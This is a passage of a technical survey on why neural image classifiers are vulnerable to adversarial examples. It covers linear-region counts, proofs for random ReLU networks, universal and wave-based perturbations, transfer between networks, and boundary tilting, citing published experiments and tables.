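Their small example is a loan model with two units, whose inputs are a person's age and income in thousands of dollars. Along the line from (20, 30) to (30, 50), the first unit goes from −1 to 2, so it switches on a third of the way along. The second goes from 4 to −2, so it switches off two thirds of the way along. These two switches divide the line into three pieces.

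With several layers of d units each, the number of linear pieces could grow as d raised to the number of layers. In practice most units don't switch, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that computing the pieces often takes seconds, even for networks with more than 60,000 units. It took over an hour on very large ImageNet networks with max-pooling.

They counted pieces for three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, along lines from an all-black image to a test image. The last column gives the number of evenly spaced gradient samples needed to estimate the gradient's contribution along the line to within 5%, using the trapezoidal rule.

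| Network | Average number of linear pieces | Gradient samples needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| convsmall | 2,583 | 92 |
| convmedium | 3,579 | 92 |
| convbig | 14,065 | 223 |

These lines are much longer than an adversarial perturbation. A CIFAR-10 image typically has an ℓ2 length of about 30, while changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74. If the pieces were evenly spaced, such a perturbation would cross roughly 150, 200 and 800 of them. This estimate is rough because the density may be different near a real image, but a perturbation seems very unlikely to stay in a single region.

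For attacks, Sotoudeh and Thakur measured the density of pieces, meaning the number of pieces divided by the length of the line. They compared the line from an image to its gradient-sign adversarial example with a line of the same length in a random direction. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in one set of results the density in the attack direction divided by the density in the random direction was:

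| Training | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 1.36 | 1.76 |
| PGD | 0.97 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| DiffAI | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.38 |

DiffAI is a training method that computes guaranteed limits on how far perturbations can move the network's output. For the ordinary network, the attack direction typically crossed 36% more pieces than a random direction did, but for about a quarter of the images it crossed no more. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that adversarial examples are associated with unusually nonlinear directions, and that the linear explanation's basic assumption is false.

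### Many crossings, but how much bending?

The counts rule out exact linearity, but the linear explanation doesn't depend on it. A curve made of a thousand short segments can be nearly straight. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognized this, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients on the later pieces of the line, weighting each piece by its length. The average difference was more than 250%. If that number measures what it seems to, the gradient at the image describes the network poorly even a short distance away.

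There are two reasons to be careful with it. The first is that an attack moves in a single direction, and only the slope in that direction affects how fast the output changes. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) at the image and (1, 2.5) a little further on. The gradient has changed by 250% of its original length, but if an attacker moves along the first coordinate, the output still increases by exactly as much as the original gradient predicted.

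The other reason is the loss function. Sotoudeh and Thakur say their starting gradient is the one used by the gradient-sign method, which is the gradient of the loss. With two classes and a lead of m for the correct logit, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the size of its slope with respect to m is 1/(1 + eᵐ). The slope is 0.0067 at a lead of 5 and 0.5 at the decision boundary, so the gradient of the loss can become 75 times as large on the way to the boundary even if the logits are perfectly linear. In this case the gradient's direction doesn't change, so the signs of its entries don't either, and the attack would be just as effective.

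In *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (2022), Cheng, Xin and colleagues assume that the attack barely changes the activation pattern, so the logits are approximately affine and all the curvature comes from the loss. From this they derive that the gradient of the loss grows exponentially with the number of attack steps, mainly along the few directions in which the loss curves most. They measured approximately exponential growth in three convolutional networks trained on MNIST, and they report that their formula predicted the real perturbations well on sixteen ReLU networks.

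Units may still switch often during an attack. Cheng and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that the switches are chaotic and hard to predict, and the fit could be good if their effects mostly cancelled. The gradient samples in the table of CIFAR-10 networks are consistent with this. If 92 samples are enough to summarize 2,583 pieces, most crossings either barely change the gradient or change it in ways that average out.

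The 2019 comparison by Roth and colleagues, described earlier, tests this more directly. The outputs of ordinary networks differed from the Jacobian's linear prediction much more than those of adversarially trained networks did. So some of the nonlinearity in ordinary networks is real, even if the 250% figure overstates it.

### Robust networks are more linear

Robust networks seem to be more linear than ordinary ones, but they should be less linear if linearity by itself made networks vulnerable. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance in networks trained to be robust with PGD or DiffAI than in ordinary ones, and measurements by Roth and colleagues also support this pattern.

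Linearity and steepness are separate properties. If the correct class leads by 4, a perturbation of length 1 changes the answer of a linear network with a slope of 10 but not of one with a slope of 1. Adversarial training can make a network both less steep and more linear. When Goodfellow and colleagues called networks too linear, they were contrasting them with functions that level off around each training point. Such a function is also linear near that point, with a slope close to zero.

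A network can also become more curved without becoming more robust. If it bends sharply near the training images, a single gradient step may go in a useless direction while an attack with many steps still succeeds. This can leave a network trained against single-step attacks vulnerable to stronger ones. In 2019, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained more robust networks by penalizing curvature, and Qin and colleagues did so by encouraging local linearity. Reducing sharp bending would be unlikely to help if too much linearity were the whole problem.

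### Controlled tests of the explanations

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tried to separate several proposed causes by changing one at a time. They used only the fast gradient sign method, because a stronger attack could have fooled every network and hidden the differences between them.

To test the role of linearity, Li and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. The networks' accuracy curves under attack crossed repeatedly, so weight decay had no clear effect on accuracy, but stronger weight decay did reduce the networks' confidence. They conclude that linearity contributes to the high confidence of wrong answers.

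But weight decay changes the size of the weights, and a network with small weights can be just as linear as one with large weights. Shrinking the last layer's weights by a common factor lowers the network's confidence without changing which class it predicts. The experiment's result was close to this, so it provides little evidence about whether linearity causes the errors.

Next they changed the output layer. The usual softmax function makes the class probabilities add up to 1, so lowering the probability of the correct class raises the probability of others. Removing this constraint lowered the network's confidence in its wrong answers. Accuracy fell more slowly under weak attacks (ε below about 0.1) but ended up lower under strong ones. They then replaced the final linear layer with units that measure the distance to stored patterns, similar to the radial basis function network of 2014,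 which considerably raised accuracy under attack.

This last result would support the linear explanation if the gain were genuine. However, the new units contain exponentials, which are almost flat far from the stored patterns. A gradient-sign attack can fail there because it has no usable gradient, even when adversarial examples exist, much as PGD can stall on networks with very large logits. An attack that doesn't use gradients would have shown whether the gain was genuine.

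The most informative experiment kept the network and the image size fixed and changed the classes. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on three datasets with 11 classes each and 1,000 training images per class:

- In the first dataset, the classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same pictures, so images from different classes could be closer together than images from the same class.
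- In the second, the classes were ordinary ImageNet categories.
- In the third, the classes were bands of brightness, with random pixel values from 0 to 23 in the first class, 24 to 47 in the second, and so on.

The network was least robust on the styles, more robust on the ImageNet categories, and most robust on the bands. It was less robust when the bands overlapped. Only the arrangement of the classes changed, while the number of pixels and the architecture stayed the same, so this agrees with Tanay and Griffin's result on half-black images.

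Li and colleagues also found that networks became less robust as the number of MNIST classes grew from two to ten, and that a CIFAR-10 network became somewhat more robust when trained without images that ten small classifiers always got wrong. They conclude that geometric factors are the more direct causes of adversarial vulnerability, and that factors such as linearity mainly magnify it.

### Why one gradient step fools a random network

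There is one kind of network for which researchers have proved the linear explanation, namely a network with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, published in 2021, study

f(x) = (1/√k) · (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x)),

where ψ is the activation function, such as ReLU. Each of the k hidden units has random Gaussian weights of variance 1/d, where d is the number of inputs, and each output weight a is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The sign of f(x) is the predicted class. A random network has no correct answers, so "adversarial" here means that a perturbation much shorter than the input changes the sign.

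They scale the input so that its length is √d. The proof then rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

- The output f(x) is of constant size, however large d is, because its random terms mostly cancel.
- The gradient also has at least a constant length.
- The gradient changes very little within any distance much shorter than √d.

The first two facts imply that, if the gradient stayed the same, a step of constant length against the output's sign would flip that sign. The third implies that the gradient stays nearly the same over that distance. So a single step works, and it is about 1/√d times as long as the input. That is 3.6% for the 784 pixels of MNIST, 1.8% for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and about 0.3% for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

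The third fact is the hardest to prove. For a smooth activation function, the second derivatives of f are at most about 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors, so moving a distance of 1 changes the gradient by at most about 1/√d. A ReLU network has no second derivatives where a unit switches, so the proof bounds how many units can switch and how much their switching can change the gradient. The proof also has to cover the worst perturbation, which may depend on the weights. Bubeck and colleagues therefore prove the bound on a fine grid of perturbations and show that the gradient changes little between grid points.

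The ReLU theorem requires the width k to be larger than a power of log d and much smaller than exp(d^0.24), so it covers networks with many more hidden units than inputs, which an earlier result by Daniely and Schacham (2020) did not. The case of exponentially wide networks remained open.

The random model also makes it possible to calculate how crossings relate to changes of slope. When a unit switches, it adds or removes a vector of length about 1/√k from the gradient. These vectors point in nearly random directions, so s of them add up to a length of only about √(s/k). The table gives expected values for d = 3,072 and k = 10,000, moving from an input of length 55 in a random direction perpendicular to it:

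| Distance moved | Units that switch | Angle between old and new gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 29 | 4° |
| 2 | 115 | 9° |
| 10 | 570 | 19° |
| 78 (an unrelated input) | 5,000 | 60° |

A perturbation of length 2 crosses more than a hundred boundaries between linear regions, but the gradient turns by only 9°. The number of linear regions is therefore a misleading measure of how nonlinear this model is over the length of an attack.

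Bubeck and colleagues also tried gradient steps on untrained ReLU networks with one to six hidden layers. With one hidden layer, a step changed the sign of the output for every input once d and k were above 50. Deeper networks also reached 100%, but needed larger d and k.

### More layers, and far too many layers

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, prove a similar theorem for any fixed number of layers, again with all weights random and Gaussian. The narrowest layer, counting the input, has to be wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, and the power grows with depth. A single gradient step then changes the sign of the output with high probability. The step's length relative to the input is still proportional to 1/√d, but the constant can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

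The difficulty is that a switch in one layer also affects the later layers. Bartlett and colleagues separate these effects by changing the activation pattern one layer at a time. In the notation of the first section, with two hidden layers, the difference between the Jacobians at x and y is

J(x) − J(y) = W₃D₂(x)W₂[D₁(x) − D₁(y)]W₁ + W₃[D₂(x) − D₂(y)]W₂D₁(y)W₁.

Each bracket contains only the units that switch in one layer. The proof shows that x and y stay close as they pass through the network, so either few units have values near enough to zero to switch, or the units that switch have a small combined effect. Narrow layers help because they map the ball of possible perturbations into fewer dimensions, so the proof has to cover fewer directions in later layers.

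Some limit on depth is necessary, because extremely deep random networks have no adversarial examples. If θ is the angle between the representations of two inputs, the next random ReLU layer is expected to give them a cosine of

sin θ/π + (1 − θ/π)·cos θ.

For two perpendicular inputs, the cosine between their representations rises from 0 to 0.32 after one layer, then to 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68 after the next three. It keeps approaching 1, so after enough layers all inputs have almost the same representation and the output is nearly constant. The output then has the same sign for every input, so no perturbation can change it.

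This robustness isn't useful, since such a network ignores its input. The theorem also requires at least d³ layers, or about 480 million for MNIST. Bartlett and colleagues don't know how sensitivity changes between a fixed depth and depths this large.

### What carries over to trained networks

Neither theorem covers trained networks, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the nearly linear behaviour. The reasoning behind the theorems can still be used to test any classifier. One gradient step is enough to change the answer if two conditions hold, either of which training can break: the gap between two logits is small compared with the gap's gradient, and that gradient is stable over the distance needed to close the gap.

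On MNIST, training evidently puts most images much further from the decision boundary than random weights would. In the random two-layer network, a perturbation of 10% of the input's length would be enough to flip the output's sign for nearly every input. With perturbations of that relative size, Johnson and Rim's trained network still classified about 71% of the test images correctly, even against AutoAttack.

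On CIFAR-10 the distances are more similar. Roth and colleagues needed a perturbation of length 1.75, or about 6% of a typical image's length, to fool an ordinary network almost every time. The random two-layer model would need about 4.5%. The comparison is loose because the ordinary network has ten classes and many layers, while the random model has two classes and a single hidden layer. Similar distances also don't prove the same cause.

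How linear a network is therefore depends on how far the input moves. In the random network with 3,072 inputs, the gradient turns by 9° over a perturbation of length 2 and by 60° between unrelated inputs. An attacker can treat the network as nearly linear around one image but still needs a different gradient for the next. Because 60° is well short of a right angle, though, the gradients at unrelated inputs are still substantially aligned, and a step along one input's gradient also changes the output at the other.

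## Perturbations that work on many inputs and many networks

A single perturbation can change a network's answer on most images, and it often does the same on other networks. This is the strongest evidence that the vulnerability does not lie entirely in the part of the map that varies with the input, because if every image had entirely different sensitive directions, a perturbation computed for one image would have little effect on another.

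A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that changes a network's answer on a large share of inputs. Researchers usually report its fooling rate, the percentage of images whose predicted label changes. This differs from the error rate because it also counts label changes on images that the network already got wrong.

### Building one perturbation from thousands of images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, start with a perturbation v of zero and go through a set of images one at a time:

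1. If x + v already has a different label from x, leave v as it is.
2. Otherwise, find the shortest extra perturbation that takes x + v across the decision boundary, and add it to v.
3. If v now exceeds the budget, move it back to the nearest point inside.

They repeat this until v fools a chosen share of the images. They built v from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten per class, and tested it on 50,000 others. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the fooling rates in percent were:

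| Network used to build v | Same network | Five other networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-F | 93.7 | 42.1–71.8 |
| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 39.9–74.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 45.5–50.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 39.2–46.2 |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 55.8–73.1 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 53.6–73.5 |

On GoogLeNet, a perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled more than 30% of new images.

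GoogLeNet assigned most of the images it misclassified to a few dominant classes, which helps explain the high fooling rates. In a linear classifier with two equally common classes, adding v shifts every image's score by the same amount, so it can fool at most about half of the images. With 1,000 classes, a perturbation that raises one class's score on every image could fool the classifier on nearly all of them.

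A network also has many universal perturbations. Computing them from the same images in a different order gave different perturbations, and the cosine between any two was at most 0.1. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-F on images altered with ten of them, a newly computed perturbation still fooled the network on 76.2% of images. After a second round of fine-tuning, the rate went back up to 80.0%.

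To see what the images have in common, they computed the shortest adversarial perturbation for many images on CaffeNet. Each perturbation is called a normal because it is perpendicular to the decision boundary where it meets the boundary. They scaled the normals to length 1, made them the columns of a matrix, and computed its singular values. These fell off much faster than the singular values of a matrix of random vectors, so most normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space.

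They then drew a random vector of ℓ2 length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors. It fooled the network on 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length from the whole space and about 85% for the universal perturbation. Restricting the vector to the subspace therefore raises the fooling rate a lot, but the choice of direction within the subspace matters at least as much.

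### A small example of a shared component

Suppose an attacker wants to raise one score, and the score's gradients at three images are (3, 4, 0, 0), (3, 0, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 4). Each gradient has length 5. All three have the same first coordinate, and each has one other nonzero coordinate, in a position where the others are zero.

A perturbation of length 1 along an image's own gradient raises the score by 5. One of the same length along the shared direction (1, 0, 0, 0) raises it by 3 on every image. That is 60% of the effect of the best attack, although the shared direction accounts for only 36% of each gradient's squared length. Both perturbations change the answer if the wrong class is behind by 2, but only the one fitted to the image does if it is behind by 4.

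An attacker who doesn't know the shared direction can stack the gradients as the rows of a matrix and compute its leading input singular vector. For these three images it points along (9, 4, 4, 4), so it still contains some of each image's own component. The table gives the rise in the score for perturbations of length 1 when the stack contains more images of the same kind, each with a coordinate of its own:

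| Images in the stack | Rise on those images | Rise on a new image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.00 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 3.79 | 2.38 |
| 16 | 3.16 | 2.85 |
| 64 | 3.04 | 2.96 |

As the stack grows, the individual components average out and the result approaches 3 on every image. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) uses essentially this method on networks that recover messages from noisy signals.

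A shared direction doesn't have to come from the fixed map. In the earlier two-input network f = h(x₁) + h(x₂), the product W₂W₁ is zero. The gradients at the four inputs in that network's first table are (10, 0), (0, 10), (10, 10) and (0, 0). If we stack them into a matrix, its leading singular vector points along (1, 1). A step in this direction has 71% of the maximum effect at the inputs where only one coordinate matters.

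In the random two-layer network of the previous section, by contrast, the shared direction is the gradient of the fixed map, which is the network without its ReLUs. Each hidden unit is on for half of all inputs, so the average gradient is half the fixed map's gradient. This average has a cosine of about 0.71 with the gradient at a typical input. Universal perturbations therefore show that the local maps have something in common, but they don't show that removing the ReLUs would reveal it.

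### Stacking the Jacobians of a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, compute a shared direction for real image classifiers. They choose a hidden layer, take the Jacobian of its output with respect to the pixels at each of 64 images, and stack the 64 Jacobians vertically into one matrix J. They look for the perturbation v that maximizes ‖Jv‖_q, subject to a limit on the largest change to any pixel. The norm ‖z‖_q is (|z₁|^q + |z₂|^q + …)^(1/q), and they mostly use q = 10, which gives most of the weight to the hidden units that change most.

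For one VGG-19 layer the full matrix would take about 30 terabytes to store, so they use a generalised form of the power method described earlier, which needs only products with the matrix. Unlike the single-image version, each round adds up the contributions of all 64 images and, between the two multiplications, raises the absolute value of each entry to the power q − 1, keeping the entry's sign. As before with an ℓ∞ limit, the round ends by replacing each entry of v with its sign.

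The stacked matrix combines the local maps J(x) for a batch of images, and each J(x) depends on that image's activation pattern. It therefore differs from both a fixed weight matrix and the local map at one image. If both norms were ℓ2, its leading singular vector would maximize the average of ‖J(x)v‖² over the batch. This average favours directions that many images share.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 10 out of 255, the best layer gave a fooling rate of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. Setting q to about 5 raised the VGG-19 rate to roughly 63%, and 16 images were enough for 56%. When Khrulkov and Oseledets ran the earlier method of adding up perturbations with 128 images, it reached only about 20%, and they estimate it would need around 3,000 images to reach 60%. One reason may be that a Jacobian contains the gradients of hundreds of thousands of hidden units, so each image provides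 far more information than the single gradient in the example.

Perturbations that caused a stronger response in the hidden layer didn't always fool the network more often. On VGG-19, the layer with the 60% rate had a singular value of 785, while a later layer had one of 3,064 and a rate of 52%. The rest of the network may discard a change that earlier layers amplified. Layers near the input generally gave better universal perturbations. One would expect this if their Jacobians vary less from image to image because fewer ReLUs come before them.

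On ResNet-50, the first convolution was the best layer. If its output was taken before the activation function, as the layer's name suggests, its Jacobian is the weight matrix, which is the same for every image. A singular vector of that matrix would then fool the network on 44% of images, a better result for fixed weights than the examples in the earlier sections might suggest.

*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) builds on the method to find perturbations that change only some of the pixels.

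### Waves as universal perturbations

Part of the reason one perturbation can work on many inputs and many convolutional networks is their architecture, which is fixed before training. A convolution layer applies the same filter at every position, so its output is a weighted sum of shifted copies of the image. If the image is a wave, such as a regular pattern of stripes, every shifted copy is a wave of the same frequency, and so is their sum. The layer can therefore change only the wave's height and position.

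For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel's left-hand neighbour from it turns a constant row of pixels into zeros and the alternating row 1, −1, 1, −1 into 2, −2, 2, −2. These two waves are singular vectors of the layer, with singular values of 0 and 2. A different filter would have different singular values but the same waves as singular vectors.

*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) proves that this still holds for a stack of convolution layers without activation functions, with or without normalization, and for a convolution layer with a skip connection, which adds the input to the output. With several colour channels, each singular vector is one wave with a particular strength in each channel. Layers that reduce the resolution mix a few frequencies. The proof assumes that the filters wrap around at the edges of the image. It doesn't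 cover ReLUs or max-pooling, so it applies to the fixed map, not the trained network.

To test whether the prediction survives the ReLUs, they added a single wave to every image. The attack needs no gradients, since one can try each frequency on a batch of images and keep the one that changes the most labels. On ImageNet they used the same wave for all four networks. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, the fooling rates in percent were:

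| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| One wave | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| Sign of the wave | 44.1 | 40.1 | 53.3 | 39.5 |
| Best published universal perturbation | 45.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 56.0 |

For the last row, Tsuzuku and Sato tried the perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had published and kept the best one for each network. A plain wave achieved roughly two thirds to three quarters of the fooling rates in that row, although only its frequency was optimized. At 20/255, the wave fooled the four networks on 62% to 76% of images.

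On CIFAR-10, with a wave chosen for each network and a budget of 10/255, the fooling rates were 51% to 82%, compared with 5% to 8% for noise. But on MNIST, even with a budget of 30/255, the best wave fooled three of four convolutional networks on less than 1% of digits.

Any perturbation can be written as a sum of waves, but a single wave is often enough to fool a convolutional network. Image statistics alone don't seem to explain this, because fully connected networks with two hidden layers, trained on the same small-image datasets, were much less sensitive to single waves. Some universal perturbations therefore seem to depend on convolution, which counts against the claim in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) that universality is fundamental to adversarial examples and doesn't depend on particular architectures. That paper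 cites successful universal attacks on object detection and image segmentation as evidence. In *Absum*, Kanai, Ida and colleagues try to make convolutional networks more robust by adding a penalty meant to reduce their sensitivity to single waves.

Perturbations fitted to single images use the same frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato found that gradient-sign perturbations on the smaller datasets were concentrated almost entirely in the frequencies the networks were most sensitive to. These perturbations can still point in different directions. Two waves of the same frequency are perpendicular if one is shifted by a quarter of a wavelength, and a perturbation can also combine waves so that they are strong in only one part of the image. Convolution can therefore determine which patterns are harmful, while each image determines where they should be placed.

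### How much stronger are perturbations fitted to one image?

At the same budget, an attacker who fits a perturbation to each image can always do at least as well as one who uses a universal perturbation, because the first attacker could use the universal perturbation on every image. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) proves this for the average loss. In their account, different images favor different perturbation directions, so a shared perturbation has to compromise between them. An attack that maximizes ordinary cross-entropy tends to cause very confident mistakes on a few images and leave others correctly classified, so they cap the loss for each image.

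Fooling rates can hide how large the advantage is, because both attacks approach 100% when the budget is generous. The length of the perturbation is more informative. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random perturbation needs an ℓ2 length of about 20,000 to fool a network on most ImageNet images. Theory says that this is roughly √d times the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation, where d is the number of inputs. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is 388, so the shortest perturbation is only about 50 long. A typical image has a length of 50,000, which gives the following comparison:

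| Perturbation | Approximate length | Share of image length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest for one image | 50 | 0.1% |
| Universal | 2,000 | 4% |
| Random | 20,000 | 40% |

So the universal perturbation is about 40 times as long as the shortest one fitted to the image. If the decision boundary near the image were flat, a perturbation of that length would cross it with a cosine of only 1/40, or 0.025, to the shortest one. Less than 0.1% of its squared length would then lie along the shortest perturbation's direction. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.0026, roughly a tenth of what is needed.

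This calculation is rough. Real boundaries curve, and images differ so much in their distance from the boundary that random perturbations of length 2,000 fool 10% of them. The overlap in real networks could be much larger than 0.025, and the rapid fall in the singular values of the normals suggests that it is. But a universal perturbation could fool most images with little overlap, even if each image's most sensitive direction were almost entirely specific to that image.

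Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested universal and image-specific attacks on eight ImageNet models, seven of which learned their features from unlabelled images. MoCoV3, the most robust of them, was 74.6% accurate on clean images, about 48% under universal attacks and 34% under image-specific ones. The two attack figures are averages over attacks of different strengths, so they don't show how the two kinds compare at equal strength.

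Mummadi and colleagues and *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) both report that adversarial training with image-specific PGD also protects against universal perturbations. This makes sense if the training shrinks the local gradients as a whole, including whatever they share. When only universal attacks matter, computing a single perturbation for each small group of training images loses less accuracy. In Mummadi and colleagues' best examples, this method made the perturbation needed to fool the network three times as large on a 200-class subset of ImageNet and five times as large for segmenting street scenes, with a loss of accuracy of at most 5%.

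Newer attacks have raised the fooling rates of universal perturbations. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) compares six ways of building a universal perturbation on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Using 500 images, the original method reached a fooling rate of 48.7% and the newest reached 96.1%. Many of the early rates were therefore limited by the search method as well as by the network.

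An attacker may not need any real images. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) lists methods that use no training data, one of which fooled AlexNet on 96.7% of photographs. The network alone must therefore contain enough information to find a direction that works on most natural images, although the search may still use activation patterns that artificial inputs produce.

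### Transfer to other networks

Perturbations fitted to a single image often fool other networks too. Two separately trained networks have different weights and different hidden units, so a unit that switches on or off in one has no counterpart in the other. For a perturbation to transfer, the two networks' outputs must therefore respond to the image in similar ways, and the transfer can't depend on the exact activation pattern.

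Perturbations can transfer between networks even if the sensitive directions change from image to image, because two networks can have Jacobians that are similar to each other at every image but very different for a dog than for a bridge. Transfer between networks and universality across images are separate properties, and some perturbations have both. A perturbation that Khrulkov and Oseledets built on VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet-50 on 47%, in both cases more than the perturbation built on that network itself. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that all three networks detect edges in their early layers and that the perturbation adds false edges.

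Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples transfer because nearly linear models that learn the same task are similar. Later sections cover explanations based on shared features or shared patterns of interference. In *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021) attribute adversarial examples to networks that approach the correct classifier at each point but not uniformly across all points. They acknowledge that this can't explain transfer between architectures.

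Transfer also varies widely between networks. On the four networks other than AlexNet in the 2025 comparison, the original universal method had fooling rates of 22% to 39% and the newest method had rates of 39% to 68%. ResNet-152 was the hardest to fool with both. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) surveys earlier work and links transfer to the complexity of the models, how perturbations align with the models' weights, and similarities between related architectures.

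*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples made on ordinary networks transfer well mainly to closely related networks, such as from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201. Examples made on adversarially trained networks fooled a wider range of targets, so training a network to resist attacks can make it a better tool for attacking others. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) reports that adversarial examples also transfer to classical classifiers that use hand-designed features.

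*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (September 2026) found that transfer depended more on the pair of networks than on the attack or the target alone. Transfer was strongly associated with shared pretraining, where both detectors started from weights trained on the same earlier task. A shared architecture mattered more for AutoAttack, while pretraining and training data mattered more for a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The experimenters didn't measure gradients or hidden representations, so the mechanism is still an open question. They also warn against treating a low transfer rate as evidence of robustness, because examples from a better-matched network may easily fool the same detector.

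## Where the decision boundary lies relative to the data

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score, and an attack succeeds when it moves an image across this boundary. Some researchers try to explain adversarial examples by where the boundary lies relative to natural images. They assume that natural images lie near a data manifold, a set with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. The training data determine where the boundary has to cross the manifold but constrain it little off the manifold.

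### Tilting the boundary

Tanay and Griffin argue that a boundary can separate the data well and still tilt so far that it passes close to nearly every image. They call this boundary tilting. It barely reduces accuracy if the boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary.

Take inputs with two coordinates, both normally distributed. The first averages −3 in class A and 3 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. A linear classifier answers B if x₁ + k·x₂ is positive. Its boundary is upright for k = 0 and leans further as k grows:

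| k | Tilt | Accuracy | Distance from (3, 0) to the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0° | 99.87% | 3.00 |
| 10 | 84.3° | 99.86% | 0.30 |
| 30 | 88.1° | 99.80% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 89.4° | 98.3% | 0.03 |
| 300 | 89.8° | 82.9% | 0.01 |

Raising k from 0 to 30 lowers accuracy by 0.07 percentage points and brings the boundary thirty times closer. The shortest path across the boundary then runs almost straight down, from (3, 0) to about (3, −0.1). This step is small, but it is ten standard deviations of the second coordinate, so it ends at a point unlike anything in the data.

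Tanay and Griffin derive a formula for the share of normally distributed points that change class when the boundary tilts. If the variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° reclassifies only 0.2% of the points, although it brings the boundary about six times closer to the data. If the second direction has no variance, tilting reclassifies no points.

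In the table, tilting the boundary only lowers accuracy, which leaves open why training would produce a tilted boundary. Tanay and Griffin attribute it to overfitting. They took their earlier images, in which the right half is black or white, and replaced 5% of them with pure noise, keeping the labels. They measured tilt as the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the two class averages. A support vector machine with regularization, which limits how closely the classifier fits the training data, misclassified 2.2% of the training images and had an angle of 3°. Without regularization, it classified every training image correctly, including the noise, and had an angle of 87°. Although this classifier is linear, the perturbations that fooled it were barely visible and looked like noise, as they do for GoogLeNet.

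On MNIST 3s and 7s, weakening the regularization in steps raised the angle from 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. The boundary never tilted along directions with no variance, because tilting there doesn't help fit the data.

Overfitting can't be the only reason for tilting, because a classifier can be accurate on new images and still be extremely tilted. When Tanay and Griffin normalized each pixel before training, the regularized classifier had a test error of 1.2% but an angle of 86°, more than at any of the earlier settings. When they rescaled every direction of variation to the same variance, test error was 1.5% and perturbations of around 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to change the answer. Rescaling enlarges tiny variations in the data, and the classifier then relies on them.

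Boundary tilting can occur in a linear classifier. With a flat boundary, the same adversarial direction works for every image of a class, which would fit the universal perturbations in the previous section. The boundary has to bend for different images to have different sensitive directions. Tanay and Griffin hypothesize that deep networks have a nonlinear equivalent of tilting, but they didn't test this.

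### A boundary that follows the data

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed the dimpled-manifold account in 2021. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) summarize it in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* as the view that ordinary training aligns the classifier with a low-dimensional, dimpled surface around the data, which makes the classifier vulnerable to imperceptible perturbations.

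A small example shows how such a boundary could classify perfectly. Suppose all the data lie on the line x₂ = 0, with class A near x₁ = −2 and x₁ = 2 and class B near x₁ = 0. Vertical lines at x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1 separate the classes at a distance of 1. The curve x₂ = 0.01·cos(πx₁/2) also separates them if everything below it counts as B. It passes 0.01 above the B points and 0.01 below the A points. The two classifiers agree on all the data, but the second has a boundary a hundred times closer to the data, and the shortest attack on it moves at a right angle to the line x₂ = 0.

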